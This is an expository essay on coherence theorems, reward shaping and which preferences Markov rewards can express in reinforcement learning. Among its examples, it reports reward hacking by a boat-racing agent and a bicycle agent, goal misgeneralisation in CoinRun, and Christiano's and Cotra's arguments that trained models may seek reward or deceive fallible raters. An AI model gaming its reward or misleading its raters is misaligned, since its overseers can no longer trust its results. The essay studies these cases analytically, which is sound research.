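A contradiction can arise only if the agent can face the same choice after different beginnings. Suppose a building has a front door and a side door, and visitors can reach prize rooms A and B from either. If a visitor who cares only about the final state goes to room A from the front door and room B from the side door, their choices contradict each other unless the rooms are equally good to them. But if each state also records which door the visitor used, "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different final states, and the visitor can rank them in any order without contradiction.

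A commenter who discussed Wentworth's test took this to its limit. Suppose the world branches like a tree, so the agent can never return to a state and there is only one route to each. Then every policy passes the test. To see why, give each final state a value of minus the number of times the agent must have departed from the policy to get there:

V(s, T) = −(departures from the policy on the only route to s).

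The agent can't undo past departures, but it can avoid making more by following the policy. So the policy is optimal from every state in the tree, including states the agent would never reach by following it from the start. The function depends only on the final state, as the theorem requires, but in a tree the final state determines the whole history.

The commenter noticed that a language model fits this description if we treat the text so far as the state. Language models write by adding tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to the end of a text. The tokens of a given text can be added in only one order, so no two paths lead to the same state. The commenter found it unsatisfying that every language model would then count as coherent, including one that produced gibberish.

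One way to avoid this problem is to define states so that different histories can lead to the same one. If an AI books flights, thousands of different conversations could end with the same seat on the same plane. We could then look for contradictions in which seats it books and ignore what it wrote along the way. But this assumes that it cares about the bookings and not the conversations.

### Measuring how coherent a policy is

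Wentworth's test gives a yes or no answer, and a single odd choice can rule out a great many values. A graded measure would be more useful for real systems. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, proposed the measure that Xu and Rivera went on to develop. For a policy π, it is the ratio

C(π) = P(π | choose a random reward function, then an optimal policy for it) / P(π | choose a policy at random).

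A policy scores above 1 if picking a reward function first makes it more likely to turn up. Even a small world has a huge number of policies, so these probabilities are hard to calculate directly, and the method uses a classifier instead. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of policies of both kinds and gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, Bayes' rule gives C(π) = p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.8 therefore gives a score of 4.

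They generated 10,000 of the ten-state, four-action worlds, all deterministic, and made sure every state had an action that stayed there. The discount factor was 0.9. In half the worlds they rewarded a random selection of moves and solved for the best policy, and in the other half they picked the policy at random. The classifier's inputs were facts about the policy and the world, but not the rewards.

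Staying in the same state was the best clue that a policy was random. The next best clue was the number of onward moves available from the states a policy visited, which tended to be higher for policies that came from reward functions. The number of steps before a policy settled into a loop also helped. Combining clues improved accuracy by only about one to four percentage points, and a small neural network did little better than logistic regression.

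This fits Wentworth's example, in which always staying put indicated that a policy had no final-state goal. But the measure allows rewards on every move, so such a policy scores low only because few reward functions make staying put the best choice everywhere.

If the discount factor were 0, an optimal agent would take the largest immediate reward in each state. With an independent random reward for each of the four actions, every action would be equally likely to be the best, so all 4¹⁰ policies (about a million) would be equally likely, and each would score exactly 1. The measure can distinguish policies only because the agents look ahead, which supports Wentworth's view that consistency places few constraints on short-sighted agents.

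The results also depended on the kind of world. When Xu, Ngo and Soto made the effects of actions random and unstructured, hardly any two of 10,000 sampled reward functions had the same optimal policy, and policies from reward functions looked much like policies picked at random. In their original worlds, the classifier also failed to tell whether a policy came from rewards on every move or only on some of them. They warn that a policy that heads for high rewards in a toy world may not make large changes to its surroundings, and such changes are closer to what people worry about.

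A follow-up, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), used a simulated taxi that picks up and drops off passengers. It compared policies rewarded only for final states with policies rewarded for every move. The classifier gave good taxi policies lower scores after the experimenters changed 70 to 80 of their actions to send the taxi round in loops. But it was less reliable for well-trained policies. Scores rose with training at first, then began to fall after about 10,000 training rounds, although there was no obvious reason to think the taxi had become less coherent. The classifier had learned from policies trained for only 1,000 rounds, so it may have picked up signs of how long a policy had trained.

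Xu and Rivera had more success with language models. They tested their classifier on models that had been scored on ten word fragments per passage, and it placed them between the models scored on one and those scored on all. This suggests that the classifier had learned something about how sparse the scoring was, but it doesn't suggest that sparse scoring gives a language model distant goals.

Some other work uses "incoherence" differently from these measurements, to mean erratic behaviour. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a study of whether the failures of advanced models look like the pursuit of a wrong goal or like a "hot mess". The study builds on a 2023 survey by Sohl-Dickstein, in which people judged smarter entities to be less coherent. A diner who always keeps their pizza behaves predictably but still fails Wentworth's test.

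### What the theorem takes for granted

One commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* thought that it assumed most of what such theorems were supposed to prove. Others had hoped to derive a utility function over outcomes from an agent's preferences, whereas Wentworth starts with values on final states and works out which policies they could explain. The commenter agreed that agents that maximise value over final states would be frightening, but wanted an argument that a superintelligence would be one.

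Wentworth replied that he used to answer this by arguing that developers care about resources such as money and time, and can easily measure how much a system uses, so they will train it to use them efficiently. He now prefers to say that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans, and so has a large effect on distant parts of the world, must behave roughly as if it were maximising a utility function over those parts. The commenter accepted that long-term planners are scarier, but thought it a big leap from having long-term plans to being a relentless optimiser. This seems right, since a person can plan for retirement for forty years and still be content with a range of retirements.

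The theorem also assumes that the agent has no gaps in its preferences. Wentworth says that coherence is about revealed preferences, and that a system has those whatever other preferences it may have. But then a gap can look like a contradiction. Suppose the diner with a gap between anchovy and pepperoni always keeps the pizza they have, even when offered the other kind with a cent, but accepts a cent added to their own. A final-state utility that made all these choices optimal would need

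u(anchovy) ≥ u(pepperoni + 1¢) ≥ u(pepperoni) ≥ u(anchovy + 1¢) ≥ u(anchovy).

All four would have to be equally good, although the diner likes the extra cent. Yet the diner never chooses an option they like less than another available one. Thornley's essay *There are no coherence theorems* is about preferences like these. Wentworth's theorem can't be used to rebut the essay, because the theorem allows only explanations that assign a number to every final state.

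Wentworth considers the lack of uncertainty the main reason to call the theorem a toy. Adding some chance to the results of actions would be easy. Allowing for an agent that doesn't know which state it is in is much harder, and Wentworth says this completely destroys the proof. Suppose three identical closed boxes each hold a different pizza, and the diner has one of them. Onion is worth 10 and the others nothing. Swapping boxes gives the same one-in-three chance of onion as keeping the first one, so a diner who always keeps their box does as well as anyone could. Someone who could see inside might watch them keep a mushroom pizza and wrongly conclude that they didn't care about pizza.

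To handle such cases, we would have to assign values to what the agent believes as well as to where it is. The agent would also have reasons to look inside a box, or to leave itself a note for later. Wentworth would like a theorem that derives the agent's probabilities along with its values, which this theorem does not do.

The same commenter doubted that "far away" has a fixed meaning. Every action has distant effects, and we can always describe the world in a way that makes those effects look like the goal. The twitching robot, for example, wears out its joints. If we describe final states by how worn the joints are, the robot looks like an agent with a long-term plan to wear them out. Wentworth answered that the theorem requires no notion of resources, only of space and time. That is true of the proof, but we still have to choose which features of a distant state to include in the description.

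Another commenter argued that some descriptions are too complicated for any physical system to use, and that the rest would mostly make the same goals natural. The first commenter didn't believe the overlap would be so large, and neither offered a proof. In practice, we can avoid the problem by choosing the description before we look at the behaviour. Suppose we decide in advance that only the number of paperclips in 3000 AD matters. If a system can reach the same two numbers from either of two starting points, and takes the larger from one and the smaller from the other, it isn't maximising any utility function that ranks the two numbers differently.

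## Does a reinforcement learning agent steer toward particular future states?

Wentworth's theorem covers only agents that gain nothing before the final step. Reinforcement learning agents usually receive rewards throughout the trajectory, and in the standard theory they maximise the return, which is the sum of those rewards. Such an agent may have no preference about which state the trajectory ends in.

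### Adding up step by step

The return is a special kind of history utility, because what each move contributes depends only on that move and not on what came before it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, work out what this assumes about preferences. They take finite trajectories as the outcomes, keep von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and add a fifth, which they call additivity. One consequence of additivity is that if part of a trajectory is already fixed, the agent can ignore that part when it chooses the rest. Their Theorem 5.1 is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some reward function r represents them through the equation

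u(a first move, then τ) = r(first move) + u(τ),

where an empty trajectory is worth 0. Applying the equation again and again turns u into a sum of rewards.

The equation has no discount factor, but a chance of stopping has the same effect. Suppose an episode has a 10% chance of ending after each move. The probability of reaching the third move is then 0.81, so a reward on that move gets the same weight as it would with a discount factor of 0.9.

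The customer who enjoys the waiter's trips to the kitchen fits this form, with one point for each swap. A diner who wants to taste as many kinds of pizza as possible doesn't, if the state lists only the current pizza and the cents. Ordering onion adds a point the first time and nothing the second. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that we can still split any history utility into steps if the reward may depend on the whole history h so far:

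r(move; h) = u(h followed by the move) − u(h).

But then the agent needs a complete memory to work out its reward. An ordinary reward function depends only on the latest move, which limits the preferences it can express.

Within those limits, an optimal agent can still do almost anything. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention, we can reward an agent for following any rule that picks one action in each state, much as Shah did for policies over whole histories. A helicopter that earns a point for every second at a certain height should hover, and a robot that earns a point for every twitch should keep twitching. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no last step, hovering and twitching each earn a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

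The hovering helicopter does steer. If a gust pushes it down, it climbs back, so it is goal-directed in the sense of making a particular future result more likely. But that result is staying at one height for a whole stretch of time, so it wouldn't sacrifice an hour of hovering to be at the right height for the last second.

### The boat and the bicycle

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed that a high score would reflect good racing.

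The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally.

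DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is an extra reward that guides an agent toward a goal it might otherwise take a long time to find. In OpenAI's account, the score was the whole reward, so circling earned more reward than racing. The scoreboard records the targets hit along the way, like the log of the waiter's trips, so even if we say that the boat was aiming at an end state with a high score, we are still describing what it did to get there.

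In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap, it gained reward while approaching the goal and lost nothing while riding away.

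*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture by Klassen (2016), reduces this problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the right-hand end. Every move loses 1 point, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. To encourage progress, suppose we add 3 points for each move to the right between the four positions. Riding straight to the goal from the far left now earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But moving right and then left again earns 2 − 1 = 1, so a bicycle that does this once before setting off gets 107, and one that does it twice gets 108. Without discounting, the bicycle can always score higher by repeating this detour once more before it finishes.

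### When only the endpoints matter

The agents controlling the boat and the bicycle both found a loop with positive total reward. We can use a ring of three rooms, A, B and C, to work out when no loop has one. The agent can move either way around the ring, and reversing a move flips the sign of its reward.

Suppose each clockwise move earns 1. A full loop from A through B and C earns 3, and there is no limit to what the agent can earn by repeating it. Now suppose the moves from A to B and from B to C earn 1 each, but the move from C to A earns −2. A full loop then earns 0. Going from A to C earns 2 by either route, because the route through B earns 1 + 1 and the direct route earns 2 by reversing a move that earns −2.

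With these rewards we can give each room a number, φ(A) = 0, φ(B) = 1 and φ(C) = 2, so that the reward for any move is the number of the room where it ends minus the number of the room where it starts. The function φ is called a potential function. It works like height above sea level, in that every path from a valley to a summit gains the same height and a walk that returns to its starting point gains none. No potential function fits the ring in which every clockwise move earns 1. B would have to be one higher than A, C one higher than B, and A one higher than C, which would make A three higher than itself.

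In general, without discounting, the return depends only on where a trajectory starts and ends exactly when some potential function gives the reward for every possible move:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s′) − φ(s).

When we add these rewards along a trajectory, the number for each state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, leaving

G(τ) = φ(sₙ) − φ(s₀).

The agent can't change where it started, so it chooses as if it had the final-state utility φ(sₙ).

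If the agent can get from any state to any other, a potential function exists exactly when the rewards around every loop add up to 0. To see why, take two routes from X to Y and one route back. Each route out forms a loop with the route back, and the rewards around both loops add up to 0, so the two routes out must have the same total reward. If the agent can't always go back, there may be few loops to check, and we have to compare the routes themselves.

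The diner who enjoys whatever pizza is on the table fails this test, because keeping an onion pizza is a one-move loop from a state to itself and earns 10. Even without discounting, ordering onion first and keeping it earns 29, while ordering it at the last step earns 9, although both evenings end with an onion pizza and two cents. To give the diner the final-state utility U instead, we could reward each change in U. Trading a mushroom pizza for an onion one would earn 9, since the pizza's worth rises by 10 and the cents fall by 1. Keeping a pizza would earn nothing, so both evenings would earn 9.

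Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove a version of this result that starts from preferences. Their Theorem 6.2 replaces additivity with a stronger axiom, path-obliviousness. Suppose an agent compares gambles L and M, which start from the same state. Now replace them with two gambles that share a different starting state but have the same probabilities of ending in each final state as L and M, respectively. The axiom requires the agent's preference to stay the same, even when these gambles are parts of larger ones. It follows that two trajectories with the same start and end are equally good.

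The theorem assumes that there is some state s₀ from which every other state is reachable. Preferences over lotteries of finite trajectories then satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and path-obliviousness if and only if there is a potential function φ such that

u(τ) = φ(s′) − φ(s)

represents them, for every trajectory τ from a state s to a state s′. The function is unique except for its unit and zero point. To construct it, we give s₀ any number we like. For every other state s, we take any trajectory from s₀ to s and add its utility to that number. The axiom guarantees that the choice of trajectory makes no difference.

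Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say that only the final result matters in chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, while the whole performance matters in gymnastics, figure skating and diving. In swimming, the state has to include the elapsed time, because otherwise a slow race and a fast one would end in the same state.

The theorem compares trajectories of every length. If every episode lasts the same number of steps, we could add a fixed amount to the reward for each move without changing what the agent does. But if the agent can affect how long the episode lasts, adding a fixed amount gives it a reason to prolong the episode, or to end it sooner if the amount is negative.

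### Shaping rewards without changing the goal

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) had already used potential functions to repair shaping rewards. In Klassen's version of the bicycle problem, the four positions get the potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also gets 9. Each move earns its original reward plus the change in potential. Moves to the right still gain 3 points, but moves to the left now lose 3. Going right and back again earns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as without the extra rewards, so the bicycle gains nothing by delaying.

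With discounting, the extra reward for a move is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) after n steps. If the potentials are bounded, γ is below 1 and there is no final step, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches zero as n grows and the total approaches −Φ(s₀). Every policy's return changes by this same amount, so the same policies remain optimal. Ng and colleagues also show that any other change to the reward function, except multiplying all rewards by a positive number, may lead to suboptimal policies unless we assume more about the MDP.

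Shaping rewards can still make a task much easier to learn. Klassen notes that if Φ(s) is the highest value the agent could achieve from s under the original rewards, the best achievable value under the new ones is 0 everywhere. An agent could then behave optimally by always taking the action with the highest expected immediate reward. Designers don't know these values in advance, but can estimate them. One test used a square grid in which moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise in a random one. Each step gave a reward of −1, so the experimenters estimated a state's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8.

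### No final state to aim at

Now suppose that F is the agent's only reward. Every policy has the same return, −Φ(s₀), so a discounted agent that runs for ever is indifferent between all of them. The ring shows how this happens. With γ = 0.9 and the same potentials as before, the clockwise moves earn 0.9, 0.8 and −2. Suppose the agent can also stay where it is. Staying earns 0 under the two earlier reward functions, but under F it earns 0.9φ(s) − φ(s), which is −0.2 per step in room C. Here are the discounted returns for an agent that starts at A:

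| What the agent does | Clockwise rewards 1, 1, 1 | Clockwise rewards 1, 1, −2 | Clockwise rewards 0.9, 0.8, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles clockwise for ever | 10 | 1.03 | 0 |
| Goes clockwise to C and stays | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Steps directly back to C and stays | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Stays at A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the agent that steps back to C receives 1.8 immediately and then loses it in small instalments that never end.

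The middle column uses the plain differences from Theorem 6.2, which don't cancel when later rewards count for less. With discounting, they add up to

G = (1 − γ)[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …] − φ(s₀).

Apart from the constant at the end, this is a weighted average of the potentials of all the states the agent visits. An agent with these rewards prefers to reach C early and spend its time there. This preference is about the whole future, much like the helicopter's.

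Removing the discount doesn't supply a final state either. The running total for an agent that circles repeats 1, 2, 0 forever. Bowling and colleagues compare policies in endless tasks by ranking one policy at least as high as another if its total is at least as high at every step from some point on. By this rule, stepping back to C and staying there is better than circling, because its total is always 2. But the rule can't rank circling against stopping at B, where the total is always 1.

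### Rewards that make survival useful

An agent that isn't aiming at an end state can still have reasons to protect itself. Suppose a machine earns 1 point per step but will break down after ten steps unless it spends five of them on repairs. The repairs earn nothing but fix it permanently. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the machine's total discounted reward is 9.6 if it never makes the repairs and 95.1 if it makes them at once. With γ = 0.5, the total is 2.00 without the repairs and only 1.94 with them, even if it leaves them until the last moment.

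The repairs would be just as useful whether the machine earned its points by circling a lagoon, hovering or twitching. Fuel, spare parts and protection from interference could be useful for the same reason, and researchers have proved theorems about when optimal agents tend to seek such things. So an agent that only wants to go in circles isn't necessarily harmless.

How far ahead an agent looks matters more here than whether its return depends on the endpoints. With γ = 0.99 and a constant reward, more than nine tenths of the agent's return comes after the first ten steps. If such an agent's rewards also depend on the state of the world, such as the number of paperclips at each step, it will behave much like one of Byrnes's consequentialists, who can care about many different future dates.

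### Reward and what the network pursues

All of this describes an agent that perfectly maximises the return. In practice, developers use rewards to adjust a neural network, and the network may end up pursuing something else. The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people often mistake a network trained with rewards for an agent that maximises them.

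In one common family of reinforcement learning methods, the network takes in observations and gives a probability for each action. The training algorithm lets it act, records the rewards, and changes the network's parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. The network need not receive the reward as an input, or represent it at all. Turner therefore compares reward to a chisel that shapes how the agent thinks, and considers it a mistake to read reward as a statement of what the agent finds good.

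Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's computations are about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those computations. Turner argues that when the robot later learns about the button, it would judge a plan to seize it and keep pressing by what it already cares about, which probably involves rubbish. He adds that training has never strengthened any inclination to go for the button. If reward were the robot's utility function, we'd expect it to carry out the plan. Turner allows that advanced agents may also come to care about reward, but doesn't expect it to be their main motive.

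Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, was sceptical. He agreed that trained policies probably aren't purely optimising anything, but argued that training searches for policies that get a lot of reward. A system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, so he would usually expect training to select for this behaviour over time. Ajeya Cotra similarly argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) that a model that aims for high ratings can outscore one that is always honest, because the people who rate its work make mistakes.

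These arguments depend on what the agent encounters in training. If the robot can never reach the button, a robot that cares about rubbish and one that cares about reward will both fill the bin and earn the same reward, so training can't favour either. But if the robot sometimes presses the button and is rewarded, then even on Turner's account training will strengthen button-pressing. The remaining dispute is over how often such opportunities will arise, and whether a system that has learned to exploit them would pursue reward more generally.

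The agent's design also matters. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess and Go, predicts the rewards that possible moves would bring and searches for moves with a high predicted return, so predicted reward is a target of its search. Turner's argument better fits a network that simply reacts to what it observes.

Bowling and colleagues separately consider the case where a designer has the preferences and a different agent does the learning. If the designer's preferences satisfy the right axioms, some reward function expresses them, but the trained network is not guaranteed to share them.

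A network can also learn an aim that matches neither the reward nor the designer's intentions. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still headed for the end. It had learned to steer toward a particular place, although the reward was only for reaching the coin.

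The same question applies to OpenAI's boat. If the researchers had stopped training it and switched off the points, it would presumably have gone on circling, unless the score on the screen affected how it steered. Someone would have had to move the targets to find out whether the boat was aiming at them or just had a habit of turning in that lagoon.

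## Which preferences over trajectories can a reward function express?

OpenAI's boat went in circles because the researchers had chosen the wrong reward, but for some tasks no Markov reward function ranks the possible behaviours in the order the designer wants. A reward function is Markov if the reward for a move depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Tasks that no such function can express are a problem for the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a number received at each step.

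### Two towns

Suppose a self-driving car passes through two towns in turn and then parks. In each town it can drive on the left or the right, and neither choice affects where it goes next. We can write its possible trips as LL, LR, RL and RR. Here is how four owners might score them:

| What the owner cares about | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the car ends up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
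| Sea views, which are on the left in both towns | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A sea view on the left in the second town, which potholes on the right in the first town make half as enjoyable | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Keeping to the same side | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first owner's utility depends only on the final state, and every trip ends in the same car park, so this owner values all trips equally. The second owner's preferences can be expressed by adding up a reward for each town. No sum of rewards fits the third owner's preferences, because in a sum, the side the car takes in the first town makes the same difference to the total whatever it does in the second. We can describe these preferences by giving each move a reward and a multiplier that applies to all later rewards.

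The fourth owner's preferences require a utility function over whole histories. Positive multipliers don't help, because the same side is still better in the second town regardless of which side the car took in the first.

Preferences over policies are more general still. A policy also specifies what the car would do in a third town its route never reaches, and an owner might care about that. Two policies that differ only in what the car would do there produce the same trip, so no history utility can rank one above the other.

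### Why no reward keeps the car on one side

Let a(L) and a(R) be the rewards for driving on each side in the first town, and b(L) and b(R) the rewards in the second, after any discounting. The four returns are

G(LL) = a(L) + b(L)
G(RR) = a(R) + b(R)
G(LR) = a(L) + b(R)
G(RL) = a(R) + b(L).

The first two returns add up the same four rewards as the last two, so

G(LL) + G(RR) = G(LR) + G(RL).

If LL and RR each had a higher return than both LR and RL, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward function can express the fourth owner's preference. If we require only that LL and RR be optimal, then LR and RL must be optimal too, because neither of their returns can exceed the best return, and the two add up to twice that.

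Changing the discount factor only rescales b(L) and b(R), so it doesn't help. The equation also holds if the car shuttles between the towns forever and does the same thing each time it is in a given town, because this multiplies all four returns by 1/(1 − γ²).

Adding one bit of memory to the state removes the obstacle. We can split the second town into two states, "second town, having driven on the left" and "second town, having driven on the right". The reward is 1 for driving on the same side in the second town as in the first, and 0 for everything else. LL and RR now earn 1, while LR and RL earn 0. The proof no longer applies, because the reward for driving on the left in the second town can now depend on what happened in the first.

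### Three kinds of task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. They consider three forms the task might take:

- Alice divides Bob's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
- She puts the policies in a partial order, which may leave some pairs uncompared.
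- She puts trajectories of a fixed length in a partial order. For example, she might want Bob to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that, to reach a halfway point in under twenty.

A reward function expresses the task if the returns from the starting state follow Alice's ranking. If she only divides the policies into acceptable and unacceptable, every acceptable policy must be optimal and every unacceptable one suboptimal.

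Abel and colleagues prove that, for each form, there is an environment with a task of that form that no Markov reward function can express. Their proof also uses two states, but Bob has to take a different action in each. Swapping the names of the two actions in one state turns this into the task of acting the same way in both. In their other example, Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state Bob never reaches, and no reward function can separate the two.

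*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the theorem as though every finite environment contained such a task. This is too strong, because in a world with only one state, a policy is just a choice of action, and Alice can express any division by giving a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest.

### Finding a reward, or finding that there isn't one

Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that constructs a suitable reward for Alice or reports that there is none. It calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. A policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. Each of Alice's demands is therefore a linear equation or inequality in the unknown rewards, and standard methods can solve these efficiently.

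If Alice has divided the policies into acceptable and unacceptable, the algorithm requires all the acceptable ones to have the same return. They must also beat their unacceptable neighbours, the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, by at least some margin ε. The algorithm then looks for the rewards that make ε as large as possible. For the car, the demands are

G(LL) = G(RR)
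G(LL) ≥ G(LR) + ε
G(LL) ≥ G(RL) + ε.

Together these imply that G(LL) + G(RR) ≥ G(LR) + G(RL) + 2ε. But the two sums of returns are equal, so ε can't be positive and the algorithm reports that no reward works.

Checking the neighbours is enough because we can turn any policy into an optimal one by improving it in one state at a time. Once this process reaches an acceptable policy, it never leaves the acceptable set, because the first step outside would be to a neighbour, which is worse. The optimal policies are therefore all acceptable. If the process starts from an unacceptable policy, it must pass through a neighbour before it reaches an optimal one, so the starting policy is no better than that neighbour.

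The algorithm is efficient only if rewards can take any value. If rewards must be 0 or 1, the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast algorithm that always solves it.

Alice may also need to know which environment Bob will be in. Suppose she can reward Bob only for being in a room, and wants him to take action 1 in room X and action 2 in room Y. If action 1 means staying and action 2 means leaving, she can reward him for being in X. If the actions have the opposite effects, she has to reward him for being in Y. No single reward for being in a room works in both cases, but a reward for the actions themselves would.

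To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested and ran the algorithm on each set. Most of their environments had four states and three actions, which gives 3⁴ = 81 policies, and the discount factor was usually 0.95. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function. Rewards could express fewer sets when the acceptable policies were more numerous or less alike, and more sets when the acceptable policies only had to beat the unacceptable ones and didn't have to be equally good.

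These experiments show that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to a few contrived examples. But people don't choose tasks by picking policies at random, so we can infer little from the results about how often a real designer would run into an inexpressible task.

In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues used the algorithm to design a reward for a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways 35% of the time. They wanted the agent to learn either of two very cautious policies. Under these policies, an agent next to the fire never steers ahead, but steers at right angles until a slip carries it forward. Over 50 runs with the designed reward, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

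### The axiom behind discounted rewards

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over lotteries of histories and ask when a Markov reward can express them. They keep von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, which give every history a utility but don't relate that utility to the utilities of the history's parts.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, does this. Let A and B be two histories, or lotteries over histories, and let t·A mean "make move t, then continue with A". The axiom requires each move t to have a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that the agent is always indifferent between these two gambles:

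- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

If we write out the expected utilities and rearrange, we get

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)].

Making move t before A or B multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t). If γ(t) is 1, the agent doesn't care which of the two it has to delay.

To get a reward function, let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of making move t and then stopping. The equation becomes

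u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A).

Repeating this step for A gives a sum of discounted rewards. Conversely, preferences that come from such a sum satisfy all five axioms. If γ(t) is the same for every move, the sum is the ordinary discounted return. If γ(t) is always 1, additivity, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's condition for undiscounted sums, can replace the fifth axiom. If γ(t) is 0 for a move, nothing after that move matters, as when an episode ends.

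Bowling and colleagues' framework explains what goes wrong in both of Abel's examples. They assume that an agent compares policies only by the histories those policies produce. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches produce the same histories, so the agent must be indifferent between them.

The task with two states violates temporal γ-indifference. For the car, let A be driving on the left in the second town and B driving on the right. If the car drove on the left in the first town, the owner prefers A, so u(A) − u(B) multiplied by the discount must be positive. The discount can't be negative, so u(A) > u(B). If the car drove on the right in the first town, the owner prefers B, and the same reasoning gives u(A) < u(B).

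Bowling and colleagues also object to defining a goal as a set of policies. If the goal already determines what to do in every state, achieving it takes no intelligence beyond following instructions. This objection is reasonable for the example with the unreachable state. It is weaker for the car's owner, who has an ordinary preference about what happens and breaks the axiom only because the state doesn't record which side the car used.

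### Rewards with multipliers

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh work out what follows from a weaker axiom, memorylessness. Suppose an agent has reached some state and is comparing two lotteries over what happens next. Its preference must be the same whatever trajectory brought it there:

τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M.

Together with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, this is equivalent to a utility function of the form

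u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number, even one above 1. The proof relies on the fact that two utility functions represent the same preferences only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. By memorylessness, the agent ranks continuations the same way before and after move t. So u(t·τ) must be a positive multiple of u(τ) plus a constant, and these two numbers are m(t) and r(t).

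With multipliers on later rewards, a trajectory can be worse overall even though each of its parts is better. Suppose a huge breakfast is worth 1 point but cuts the value of later meals to a tenth, while skipping breakfast is worth 0 and doesn't affect lunch. Lunch is worth 5 at a good restaurant and 4 at an ordinary one. The huge breakfast and the good lunch total 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5, while no breakfast and the ordinary lunch total 4. This can't happen with a plain sum of rewards, because improving each part then always improves the total.

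By lunchtime, this person no longer needs to remember breakfast to choose a restaurant, because the multiplier affects both restaurants equally and the good one is still better. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove more generally that if every policy has a well-defined long-run value, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state.

### More than one number per move

A designer could also give several rewards for each move and set a minimum for each reward's total. Suppose the car earns +1 for driving on the right in the first town and −1 for driving on the right in the second. LL and RR total 0, RL totals 1 and LR totals −1. If the designer adds a second reward that is always the negative of the first and requires both totals to be at least 0, only LL and RR pass.

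Miura (2022), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that this method can express any division of deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable, provided no acceptable policy has the same discounted frequency of every action in every state as an unacceptable one. The method needs at most as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies.

The theorem doesn't extend to all policies that involve chance. Suppose the car tosses a coin in each town to decide which side to use. Both of its expected totals are 0, so it meets the minimums, although it changes sides half the time. Adding more Markov rewards wouldn't rule this car out, because in each town it uses each side as often as a car that tosses a single coin and sticks with the result. It therefore meets any minimums that both LL and RR meet. To tell the two cars apart, we need to remember which side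 each car used in the first town.

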